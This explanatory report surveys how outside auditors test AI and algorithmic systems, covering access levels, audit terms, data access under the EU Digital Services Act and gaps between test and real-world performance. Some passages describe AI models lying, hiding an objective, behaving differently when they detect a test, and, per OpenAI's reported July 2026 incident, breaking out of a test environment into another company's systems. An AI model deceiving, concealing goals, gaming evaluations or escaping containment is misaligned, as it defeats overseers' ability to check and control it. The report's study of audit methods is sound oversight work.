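At the start of 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading AI models were voluntary, and the auditors worked mainly with black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued that this was inadequate and set a bad precedent, because early practices tend to become rules. In 2021, Google had told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing, a claim that Casper and colleagues called unsubstantiated.

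Besides the problem of rare failures, they objected that black-box results depend heavily on which inputs the auditor chooses. A company that learns the test cases can also correct the system's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. When an auditor finds a fault, black-box access offers little help in repairing it. They also warned that weak audits can give false reassurance.

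Cen and Alur defend black-box audits mainly on practical grounds. The auditor doesn't need the company's secrets, and the same test works whatever is inside the system, even after the company retrains or replaces the model. This makes audits cheap enough to repeat often. Cen and colleagues compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car. Full access would also let the auditor inspect every component, but that takes more expertise, and the crash test may already answer the question.

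Despite these advantages, an auditor can reuse the test after the model changes but can't rely on the earlier result. Cen and Alur also acknowledge that frequent testing increases the risk of false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a compliant system, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm, unless the auditor corrects for the repetition.

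Black-box results are certain to match how the AI would behave in practice only if the company passes on the model's real answers and the model behaves the same way when it detects a test. Cen and Alur's claim that the results are certain to match is therefore too strong.

Casper and colleagues conceded that deeper access does not guarantee a rigorous audit, and that some black-box attacks on language models, including prompts written by people, work as well as white-box ones. Cen and Alur conceded that auditors cannot learn a developer's intentions or working practices from black-box tests, and that such tests may not help a person who wants to contest a decision. They recommended adding carefully chosen access to data, procedures and model design. They still thought black-box access was often enough, but Casper and colleagues wanted deeper access whenever the stakes justified closer scrutiny.

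### What more access buys

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) later tested the question by experiment in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each network's size, how much of the target model it could see and how many queries it could make.

The first task was to estimate the demographic parity gap of simple classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes. Going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by between 0.04 and 0.10 when the auditing network was fairly large. Seeing inside the classifier reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, as expected, since the parity gap depends only on the outputs.

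In the second task, a simulated company sometimes returned the classifier's answer to a different input than the auditor had sent. Goyal and colleagues scored how well auditors detected this on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, however much data or computing power it had. Access to the classifier's internals raised the score by about 0.2 on average.

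The third task was to detect lies by four openly available language models. Without access to the models' internal layers, auditing networks trained on 3,000 example conversations scored 0.90. With access to one layer, they scored 0.92 when trained on 100 conversations and 0.98 when trained on 3,000. Access to more layers added little for most of the models. But on kinds of lie that the networks had not seen in training, the average score fell to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. More access sometimes made these results worse, possibly because the networks had learned the peculiarities of the training examples.

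An auditor who cannot see inside a hiring model should ask for more queries instead, and may lose little. An auditor who suspects the company of swapping answers has much more reason to insist on deeper access. The figures may not carry over to real audits. The first two tasks used small artificial models, and all three gave the auditing networks practice examples with known answers, which a real auditor may not have. Other methods might also do better with the same access.

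Other recent evidence on the value of white-box access is mixed. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which Marks and colleagues gave teams a model with a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found the objective, while a team with only black-box access did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result does not show how much the weights alone helped. In another comparison, white-box lie detectors only slightly outperformed black-box ones.

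### The terms that decide an audit's worth

OpenAI says that in July 2026 some of its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR carried out the only outside investigation, and Goyal and colleagues describe its terms. Three researchers had inside access that most outsiders lack, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not check for themselves how it would behave in a similar situation. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

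The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says outside evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most models. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer period can delay a release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime, so the auditor's results describe a version nobody will use.

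A company may grant access for a month and still allow too few queries to be useful. At 1,000 queries a day, searching for a fault that affects 1 input in 10,000 would take about 30 days. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators have struggled with very low query limits, and with software errors that appear only after hours of testing. Companies also often decline to promise that they won't train on the auditor's questions, which could make those questions unreliable in later audits.

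If a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the auditor can't tell whether it could have done so. Testing a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse, helps to find out. The auditor also needs the ordinary version to check whether its safeguards work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, says a version with limited safety training may be helpful in some assessments, if the assessor can keep it secure.

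In interviews, staff can explain how a written procedure works in practice and why someone overrode it. But when Brundage and colleagues reviewed the deepest outside assessments of frontier AI up to January 2026, they knew of only one staff interview. An auditor who may speak only to people the company selects, or only with a manager present, will probably learn less.

**Publication and review of drafts.** A company has good reason to see a draft, since it can correct factual errors and spot details that would help an attacker. But it may also press the auditor to soften the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct facts but not influence findings, and would have auditors state whether the cuts to the public version are reasonable. Most audit contracts are now confidential, so readers seldom know what an auditor agreed not to say.

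Even a fair system of redaction leaves the public with conclusions it cannot check. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood, distinguishes reports that set out their evidence from reports in which the assessor says, in effect, that things look fine for reasons that cannot be disclosed. The second kind can draw on better evidence, but readers have to trust the assessor's judgement as well as the assessor's honesty.

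Buck also asks what an assessor should do when a company refuses access. If the assessor makes a best guess, a company with something to hide does better by refusing. If the assessor assumes the worst, the rating may be wrong, and people inside the company will know it. For example, the website AI Lab Watch marked Google down for disclosing little about its security, and some Google DeepMind employees found the rating less credible as a result. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses without adequate justification, with a fair process for settling disagreements. Reporting the refusal separately from the findings would probably be most useful to readers.

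Standard terms would reduce bargaining over access. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, requires "sufficient technical access" but does not specify what access is sufficient for each purpose. The EU code asks for "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to fill this gap. Minor updates might need only black-box access and basic information, large jumps in ability would need grey-box access and fuller records, and the most consequential releases would need white-box access and comprehensive records. These levels are the researchers' reading of the code, and regulators need not adopt them.

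### Keeping secrets while opening the door

Developers do not dispute that some outsiders need confidential information, but they want to limit how much they share. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors should receive only the minimum necessary and companies should protect their weights and training data. But an auditor may not know which documents matter until they have read them.

When one company considers buying another, it may send a "clean team" to read the target's confidential files. Its members take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. They often work in a "clean room", an isolated office or computer system from which they cannot freely take copies. An AI company could likewise have auditors read documents on its premises, on monitored devices, through accounts that expire when the audit ends. It could also divide the work so that no single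 auditor sees everything.

The International Atomic Energy Agency is a precedent on a larger scale. Casper and colleagues note that it employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. But these inspections are based on international agreements, while most AI companies admit auditors voluntarily.

Remote analysis can avoid travel and the handover of weights. The auditor writes a program, and the company runs it on the model using its own computers and returns the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, because the auditor can run white-box methods without being able to copy the model. In one version, the auditor first develops the program on a mock model and mock data, then submits it to run on the real ones. The company still has to check the results, since certain combinations would let someone reconstruct the weights. Casper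 and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for ruling on requests that the company considers unsafe.

Auditors also need to keep their tests secret from the company, because a company that can watch the tests can prepare its next model for them. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that also prevent the company from observing or influencing the audit. This is harder to arrange when the auditor works in the company's office on its computers.

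Some risk remains, because an auditor who works for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Casper and colleagues answer that employees may pose a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from each other. Confidentiality agreements and professional penalties can apply to auditors as they do to employees. These safeguards also take staff time, which a large developer can spare more easily than a small one.

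### Auditing without permission

Independent auditors often open an ordinary account and accept the same terms of service as any customer. Those terms may forbid automated queries or attempts to make a model produce harmful content, although a safety test may require both. The company can then close the account, which ends the audit, or threaten to sue for breach of contract. Even an auditor who would win in court may stop the work because of the cost of a defence.

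Such rules have a legitimate purpose, because a researcher who tries to extract bomb-making instructions looks much like a criminal who does the same. A safe harbour would protect researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. Legal protection would shield them from lawsuits, and technical protection would stop the company from closing their accounts for permitted research. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which co-organised an October 2024 workshop, many speakers there supported both kinds and pointed to software security, where people who report flaws already had legal protections and rewards.

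It also had clearer rules about whom to tell. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that he had no settled procedure for reporting flaws in AI models beyond writing a paper and posting it online. A flaw in a model may affect every company that has built a product on that model, so telling only the developer may leave many users exposed. Another speaker, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, presented a scheme for coordinated reporting that included a process for deciding whether a reported flaw is real.

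The main difficulty is defining good faith without letting the company decide who qualifies. Critics may not get protection if it depends on the developer's approval, but if anyone can claim it afterwards, it may shelter people who cause harm and call it research. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments and developers offer targeted protection to auditors who follow established practices, and say it should not leave victims of real harm without a remedy. Even a generous safe harbour would protect only the access researchers already have, and would not entitle them to see the weights, read the documents or interview the staff.

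## Getting data about how the system is used

Whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike in practice depends on who applies through it as well as on the model. An auditor can find evidence about those applicants in the records of the employer that uses the tool, but not in weights, documents or interviews.

### The records an auditor asks for

| Record | What it makes measurable | Common difficulty |
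|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the applications the tool received | Who meets the system, and whether it treats similar people alike | Applications contain personal details |
| The tool's scores and recommendations | How often it favours an applicant, and what another cut-off would change | Some companies keep only the final decision |
| Group membership | The gap between groups | The company may never have asked |
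| Overrides by staff | What human users change | Staff may not log their reasons |
| Outcomes, such as later job performance | How often the tool was wrong, and for whom | Outcomes exist only for the people accepted |

Overrides can reverse an audit's result. If a tool recommends 300 of 1,000 men and 280 of 1,000 women, the demographic parity gap is 0.02. If recruiters then reject 10 of those men and 60 of those women, the employer interviews 29% of the men and 22% of the women, and the gap grows to 0.07. An auditor who saw only the recommendations would pass this employer under a limit of 0.05.

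Outcome data can also mislead auditors. An employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Auditors of reoffending scores usually rely on records of new arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

Outsiders have often struggled to get this data. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) notes that ProPublica obtained its COMPAS data through a public-records request, and that two researchers needed court orders to get data on a risk score that US immigration authorities use. The French campaign group La Quadrature du Net had no claimants' records when it examined the family allowance fund's fraud-detection model in 2023, so it rebuilt the model and ran it on invented claimants.

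### Testing on the wrong population

Auditors can use invented people to test how a model treats a particular kind of person, but to measure the overall gap this way, they must mix the kinds in the right proportions.

A hiring tool might accept 50% of experienced applicants of either sex, but 30% of male school-leavers and 10% of female ones. If 80% of the real applicants of each sex are school-leavers, the tool accepts 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 34% of men and 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 18% of women, a gap of 16 percentage points. An auditor who assumes that 20% are school-leavers gets 46% and 42%, a gap of 4 points, and passes the tool. Testing more applications in the same proportions would make the auditor more confident in the 4-point figure without correcting it.

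Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, call this error population bias. They prove that it can be as large as the "total variation distance" between the auditor's population and the real one, which is the largest difference between any group's share of one population and its share of the other. In the example, that distance is 0.6, because school-leavers make up 80% of one population and 20% of the other, while the error is 0.12. The error would reach 0.6 if the tool accepted every male school-leaver and no female ones.

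They also measured the bias on US census data. They trained a model on data from Californians to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and the true gap between men and women in its predictions was 0.01. When they used people from another state as the audit set, the estimate of that gap was wrong by about 0.13 on average. With data from Utah, Wyoming or any of four other states, an auditor who tolerated a gap of up to 0.2 would have reached the wrong verdict.

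Public statistics can help an auditor estimate who the system is used on, but people who apply for a job or claim a benefit may differ a good deal from the general public. Usually only the company or agency that runs the system knows how they differ.

### What trimmed data does to an audit

Companies that agree to share records often cut them down first, partly to protect privacy. They may send a small sample, delete columns, release only totals or substitute artificial records. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits to see which of these practices mislead the auditor.

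The researchers built two models. One predicted whether people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years, using data on 25,835 people. The other predicted whether people on low incomes in New York State had public health insurance, using data on 221,702. The researchers kept 30% of the records for the audit and measured the disparity between racial groups, with a 95% confidence interval. Then they degraded the audit data in one way at a time and counted how many of the new estimates fell inside the original interval. They repeated this over 100 random splits of the data. They also created versions with large disparities, by relabelling the race of most people in the data, because both models showed fairly small ones.

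The simulated auditors had one of three levels of access: totals for each group, individual records with the model's decisions, or individual records without the decisions. Auditors at the third level had to train their own copy of the model.

| What the auditor receives | Effect on the estimates |
|---|---|
| Group totals with random noise added | Seldom misleading, unless the noise is heavy or the sample small |
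| 30% of the audit records | 68% fall inside the original interval |
| 1,000 records, when the true gap is 0.07 | More than 10% suggest bias against the wrong group |
| 500 records, same gap | 25% suggest bias against the wrong group |
| Records with 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% fall inside the interval, or 25% if the auditor must copy the model |
| Artificial records | At most 8% fall inside the interval, and under 1% when the disparity is large |

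An estimate can fall outside the interval and still lead to the right conclusion, so these percentages somewhat overstate the problem. When a model was heavily biased, even a small sample rarely pointed to the wrong group. But the task was one of the simplest in auditing, and the simulated auditors knew everyone's race and the true outcomes. The researchers also tested each fault separately, while real data may have several at once.

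Deleting columns does not harm the estimate if the company has already attached the model's decisions to the records, but it can make the estimate unreliable if the auditor has to run the model on the remaining columns. The estimates became unreliable after the researchers removed five to seven of the least important columns from the parole data, but after only two or three from the insurance data. An auditor who does not know which columns the model uses cannot tell whether any are missing.

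Synthetic data consists of artificial records, generated by a program that has learned the patterns in real ones. In this study it consistently understated disparities, and one well-known generator, PrivBayes, produced data that suggested equal treatment however biased the model was. Missing columns also tended to hide large disparities. In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), a summary of the work for general readers, Zaccour and colleagues conclude that a worrying disparity deserves attention even if the data is imperfect. That rule works well for missing columns but less well for missing values, because values missing from only one group made a model that treated both groups alike look biased.

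Totals with random noise added worked well. The usual method is differential privacy, which adds enough noise that the published figures would look nearly the same with or without any one person's record. A smaller value of its parameter, epsilon, means more noise and more privacy. With more than 5,000 records, estimates were still reliable at an epsilon of 0.05, but with 1,000 records, epsilon had to be about 0.5.

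Totals can be enough to win a case. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the tax authority's childcare-benefit fraud algorithm using only counts of its right and wrong predictions for each group, and the analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government. But totals do not help an auditor explain a disparity or examine a group that the organisation did not count separately. Zaccour and colleagues want organisations to publish totals at a minimum and to give auditors secure access to individual records.

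### One release of disguised records

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose a way for the company to reveal its population without revealing its customers. P2NIA, short for Privacy-Preserving Non-Iterative Auditing, replaces a long series of queries with one exchange:

1. The auditor tells the company which groups to compare and how many records to supply.
2. The company runs its model on its own data and attaches the decision to each record.
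3. The company prepares a disguise, either a rule for randomly changing the real records or a generator of synthetic ones.
4. It produces the requested number of disguised records.
5. It sends them to the auditor.
6. The auditor calculates the gap.

This seems to conflict with the warning in *Access Denied*, since two of the three versions that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested use synthetic data. But they set their generators to preserve the relationships between group, decision and true outcome, which an auditor needs to measure a disparity. The general-purpose generators in the Oxford study had to learn the patterns from the data. A company could therefore supply synthetic data that is useful for a question fixed in advance but might mislead an auditor who later asked a different one.

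In tests on two census datasets, P2NIA mostly came much closer to the true gap than a black-box audit did. The comparison overstates P2NIA's advantage, because the black-box auditor chose every attribute of its invented people at random, whereas a competent auditor would at least consult a census to see which ages, jobs and incomes are common.

The privacy guarantee was also weak in the main tests, which set epsilon at 10. At that setting, one person's record can make a particular result up to about 22,000 times more likely, compared with 2.7 times at an epsilon of 1. Accuracy fell as the researchers strengthened the guarantee, and on one dataset the synthetic versions gave unstable estimates at intermediate settings. The company carries out steps 2 to 5 alone, so the scheme does not protect against a company that deliberately alters the answers.

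### When nobody recorded the group

All these calculations require knowing which group each person belongs to. EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, and US rules generally stop lenders from asking about race, except for mortgages. These rules protect people from leaks and from misuse by decision-makers, but they also make it harder to prove that a lender or employer is discriminating. The EU's AI Act allows some use of such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards, but this doesn't help if nobody collected the data.

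Auditors sometimes guess a person's ethnicity from their surname and address. Wrong guesses usually shrink the measured gap between groups. If a lender approves 30% of one group and 20% of another equally large group, and the auditor puts a random 20% of each in the wrong group, the measured rates become 28% and 22%, and the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 6. Real mistakes are seldom random, though. Members of a minority who live in mostly white districts may be both easier to mislabel and richer than average, which could bias the estimate in either direction. Zaccour and colleagues cite research showing that such guesses are an unreliable basis for measuring disparities.

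Asking people directly gives better labels, but those who fear discrimination may refuse to answer. Randomised response, an old survey technique and the basis of one version of P2NIA, can reassure them. For example, each applicant privately uses a random device that has a 75% chance of telling them to answer truthfully and a 25% chance of telling them to give the opposite answer, so nobody else can be sure whether any one answer is true. If 40% of accepted applicants say they belong to a minority, the true share *x* satisfies 0.75*x* + 0.25(1 − *x*) = 0.40, so *x* is 0.30. The auditor does the same for rejected applicants and can then work out each group's acceptance rate. This method needs a larger sample than direct questions, because the randomness more than doubles the margin of error in this example.

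Auditors can submit identical applications under different names without any data about real applicants, but this shows only whether the tool reacts to the name. It would not reveal whether the tool marks applicants down for career breaks, which more women than men take.

### Asking a platform for its data in the EU

Until recently, researchers could get internal data from a social media company only if it chose to share. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives them a legal route to it. The article applies to "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to this group in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 37 makes the same companies pay for yearly audits.

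Researchers can apply directly to a platform for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts, under Article 40(12). For internal data they need the status of "vetted researcher" under Article 40(4). Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, sets out seven conditions. Applicants must:

- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
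- disclose their funding
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential
- show that the data and the period requested are necessary and proportionate
- study systemic risks in the EU or measures against them
- commit to publishing the results free of charge

Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights or children. The article therefore does not help someone who wants to audit an employer's hiring software or a welfare agency. Applicants need not live in the EU.

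Researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the authority that each member state appoints under the Act. They may apply through their own country's coordinator, which gives an opinion, but the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. That is often Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in September 2025, according to its *Researcher survey report* (2025).

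If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it does not have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. According to the law firm Matheson, there may then be mediation, then an access agreement and continued monitoring, during which the researchers can lose their access.

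Researchers can ask for much more than a platform normally shows outsiders. In a conference talk reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS suggested requesting records of how platforms profile users and flag problematic content. Researchers have also called for the results of the experiments that platforms constantly run on their own features. But applicants have to guess at much of what data exists, because the data catalogues that platforms must publish are still superficial.

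The early applicants found the procedure hard. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, for data on how paid influencers and live streams spread political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They wanted posts, reports of rule-breaking content and the internal guidelines that moderators follow. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) recount in *If at first you don't succeed* that the Irish regulator rejected their application in February 2026 for not meeting five of the seven conditions. It did not accept their proof that they worked at universities because the documents were not in one of its official languages. It also found that they had not adequately justified the data and periods they asked for, or shown that they could keep the data secure.

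They had prepared it like a research grant application, and concluded that they should have treated it as a legal case and involved the university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They accept that data this sensitive needs strict safeguards. But a small research group or charity may have no lawyers or security staff, so the safeguards also favour large universities.

The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had obtained internal data by then. In mid-September, almost eleven months after the new right took effect, Bruns wrote that the coordinators had still not approved any applications, although they often went through several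 rounds of questions with applicants.

### The fine on X

Researchers have had more success getting public data, though how much depends heavily on the platform. Bruns reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had breached the Act. One of the three breaches was X's failure to give researchers proper access to public data, which accounted for €40 million of the fine. The other two, according to EU Reporter, concerned its misleading use of blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. These accounted for €45 million and €35 million respectively. The Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

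The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the plan, which the Commission accepted in July 2026. X will screen applications faster, provide public data free of charge and stop using its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping (collecting public posts automatically). X has six months to make these changes and must then submit an outside audit of them. In June, the board of national coordinators had advised that the action plan as a whole was insufficient because X's plans for this audit were inadequate. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

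X has also challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. A challenge does not by itself suspend a company's duties, but if X won on the point about researchers, the Commission would lose much of its basis for enforcing that part of the plan.

### When the supplied data is wrong

Even a company that cooperates can supply faulty data. Social Science One, a partnership between academics and Facebook that began in 2018, gave researchers a large dataset on the web links people shared and viewed. In September 2021, the New York Times reported, Facebook admitted that the US figures left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it had not been able to infer. Researchers studying how misinformation spread had unknowingly measured it among the more politically engaged users, and a larger dataset with the same omission would not have corrected the bias.

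Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the fault by comparing the dataset with Facebook's published report on its most widely viewed content. Facebook called the fault a technical error and apologised. Nothing suggests that the company meant to mislead anyone, but some researchers had already spent years working with the data.

TikTok gives approved researchers an interface that lets their programs request data on public posts. Goanta and Iamnitchi call it "mysteriously incomplete and buggy", and their failed application included a request for public posts that they could not get through it. In 2025 researchers at AI Forensics, a European non-profit organisation, tested the interface with videos from the feeds of volunteers who had donated their data. It returned no information for about one video in eight. The missing videos included advertisements and posts from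 TikTok's own accounts, and there was no apparent reason for the gaps. TikTok approves a high proportion of applications, but an approved researcher studying paid political content could still miss the posts they were looking for.

In both cases, researchers noticed the fault because they had a second source to compare with the company's data. An auditor can arrange one in advance by recruiting a few hundred users to donate their records, or by posting some test videos and checking whether the interface returns them. With a hiring tool, the auditor could ask some applicants for their confirmation emails and look for those applications in the employer's files.

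## Comparing test results with performance in use

A system may do worse once people depend on it than it did in an audit, even if the company hands over complete records and unaltered answers and the auditor tests the system accurately. It may be given different cases from those in the test or run with different settings, and its users may respond to its output in ways that nobody tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between AI systems' results before release and their performance in the real world. If an auditor can trace the gap to a cause, they can tell the company what to fix.

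### A different population

A change in who the system meets can make its alarms less reliable, even if it handles each kind of case exactly as before. Take a classifier with a sensitivity of 80%, which means that it flags 80% of the truly positive cases, and a specificity of 90%, which means that it correctly leaves 90% of the negative cases alone. The share of its alarms that are right, called the positive predictive value (PPV), also depends on prevalence, the share of all cases that are positive:

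PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If 20% of cases are positive, the PPV is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08), or about 67%. If 5% are positive, it is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

| Positive cases | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
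| 500 (50%) | 400 | 50 | 89% | 85% |
| 200 (20%) | 160 | 80 | 67% | 88% |
| 50 (5%) | 40 | 95 | 30% | 89.5% |

Overall accuracy rises even though a larger share of alarms are false, because the classifier does better on negative cases and there are more of them in use. A company that reported only accuracy would show a slight improvement while its investigators spent most of their time on false alarms. Developers often include many positive cases in test collections, since a handful is too few to show much about what the system misses. An auditor should therefore ask for the prevalence of positive cases in the test and in use, and recalculate the test results for the prevalence in use.

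The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one population to the next. In hospitals, they often don't.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

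Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked scores from Epic's sepsis prediction model against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and 7% of the stays involved sepsis. Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, and guessing gives 0.5. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

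The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that only 12% of the alerts from Epic's tool were right. It attributes the discrepancy with Epic's own results largely to how sepsis was defined. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he considered a definition based on billing codes imprecise and not the one that matters clinically to hospitals or patients.

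The model's performance also depended on the patients. A later study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A higher rate of sepsis alone would have made the alerts more reliable. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other conditions in very sick patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies of the model and reports an AUC of 0.65, close to the original Michigan result.

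In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and it outperformed the old version at every site. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

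Even the better model produced many false alarms. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site, 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. To catch one case that would begin within four hours, staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts.

The 60% figure also leaves some patients out. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there. The exclusion is reasonable for judging the model, but a hospital deciding how much to rely on the model needs the lower figure.

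### Different settings around the same model

The four health systems needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases. On a scale from 0 to 100, Michigan's was 14 and Emory Healthcare's was 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory's staff would have faced more false alarms with Michigan's. A vendor's test result at one threshold is therefore a poor guide to performance at a hospital that uses another.

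The settings around a chatbot are harder to see. Researchers usually test language models through an API, which lets their own programs send questions to the model. Most people use a website or app, where the company may add hidden instructions, filters and other software between the user and the model.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions through the API and the chatbot interface to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ranges. They submitted the two copies of each question within seconds of each other, opened a new chat every time and turned off personalisation. Across nine standard tests, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

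Some tests showed much larger differences than that average. One measured whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story of a moral dispute, even when the researchers reverse the roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better on it through the API than in the chat interface. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.3 Instant did better in the chat interface (93.9%) than through the API (91.5%). It ranked below GPT 5.4 Thinking on that test through the API but above it in the chat interface, so a buyer who relied on the API ranking would have picked the model that did worse in the chat interface.

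Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chat results through the API. For five of the systems, they added publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions. The average size of the gap, regardless of direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the settings that control randomness and reasoning did not reliably close the gap. The companies may also have been running slightly different models through the API and the chat interface, which the researchers could not check. Whatever the cause, an auditor making a claim about the chatbot should test it through the chat interface.

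Some changes do not show up in standard tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

### People who respond to the output

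A correct warning doesn't help a patient if the clinician ignores it. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, ran into this problem in 2025 with AI Consult, which uses a language model to check clinicians' notes for mistakes. A serious concern triggers a red alert, which the clinician has to acknowledge but doesn't have to follow.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Penda gave the AI tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the others, it ran the same checks but hid the results, so it could see which alerts they would have received. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red alerts left only slightly fewer of the flagged problems uncorrected than clinicians who didn't. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound.

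The clinics had practical problems that earlier testing had not revealed. The software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and some clinicians wrote up a visit only after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda made the software faster, coached staff and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. Independent physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

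OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians also based their ratings on written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could raise the ratings more than it improves the care. When Penda telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. An auditor who had tested only the model's advice could not have predicted either the poor first month or the later improvement.

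People can also trust a system too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined 736 paired decisions by 46 physicians, who did not know that the model's answer or its citations were wrong in some of the cases. The model's help made the physicians more accurate overall, but some of them relied on it when it was wrong. An average improvement can therefore hide mistakes that a physician working alone would not have made.

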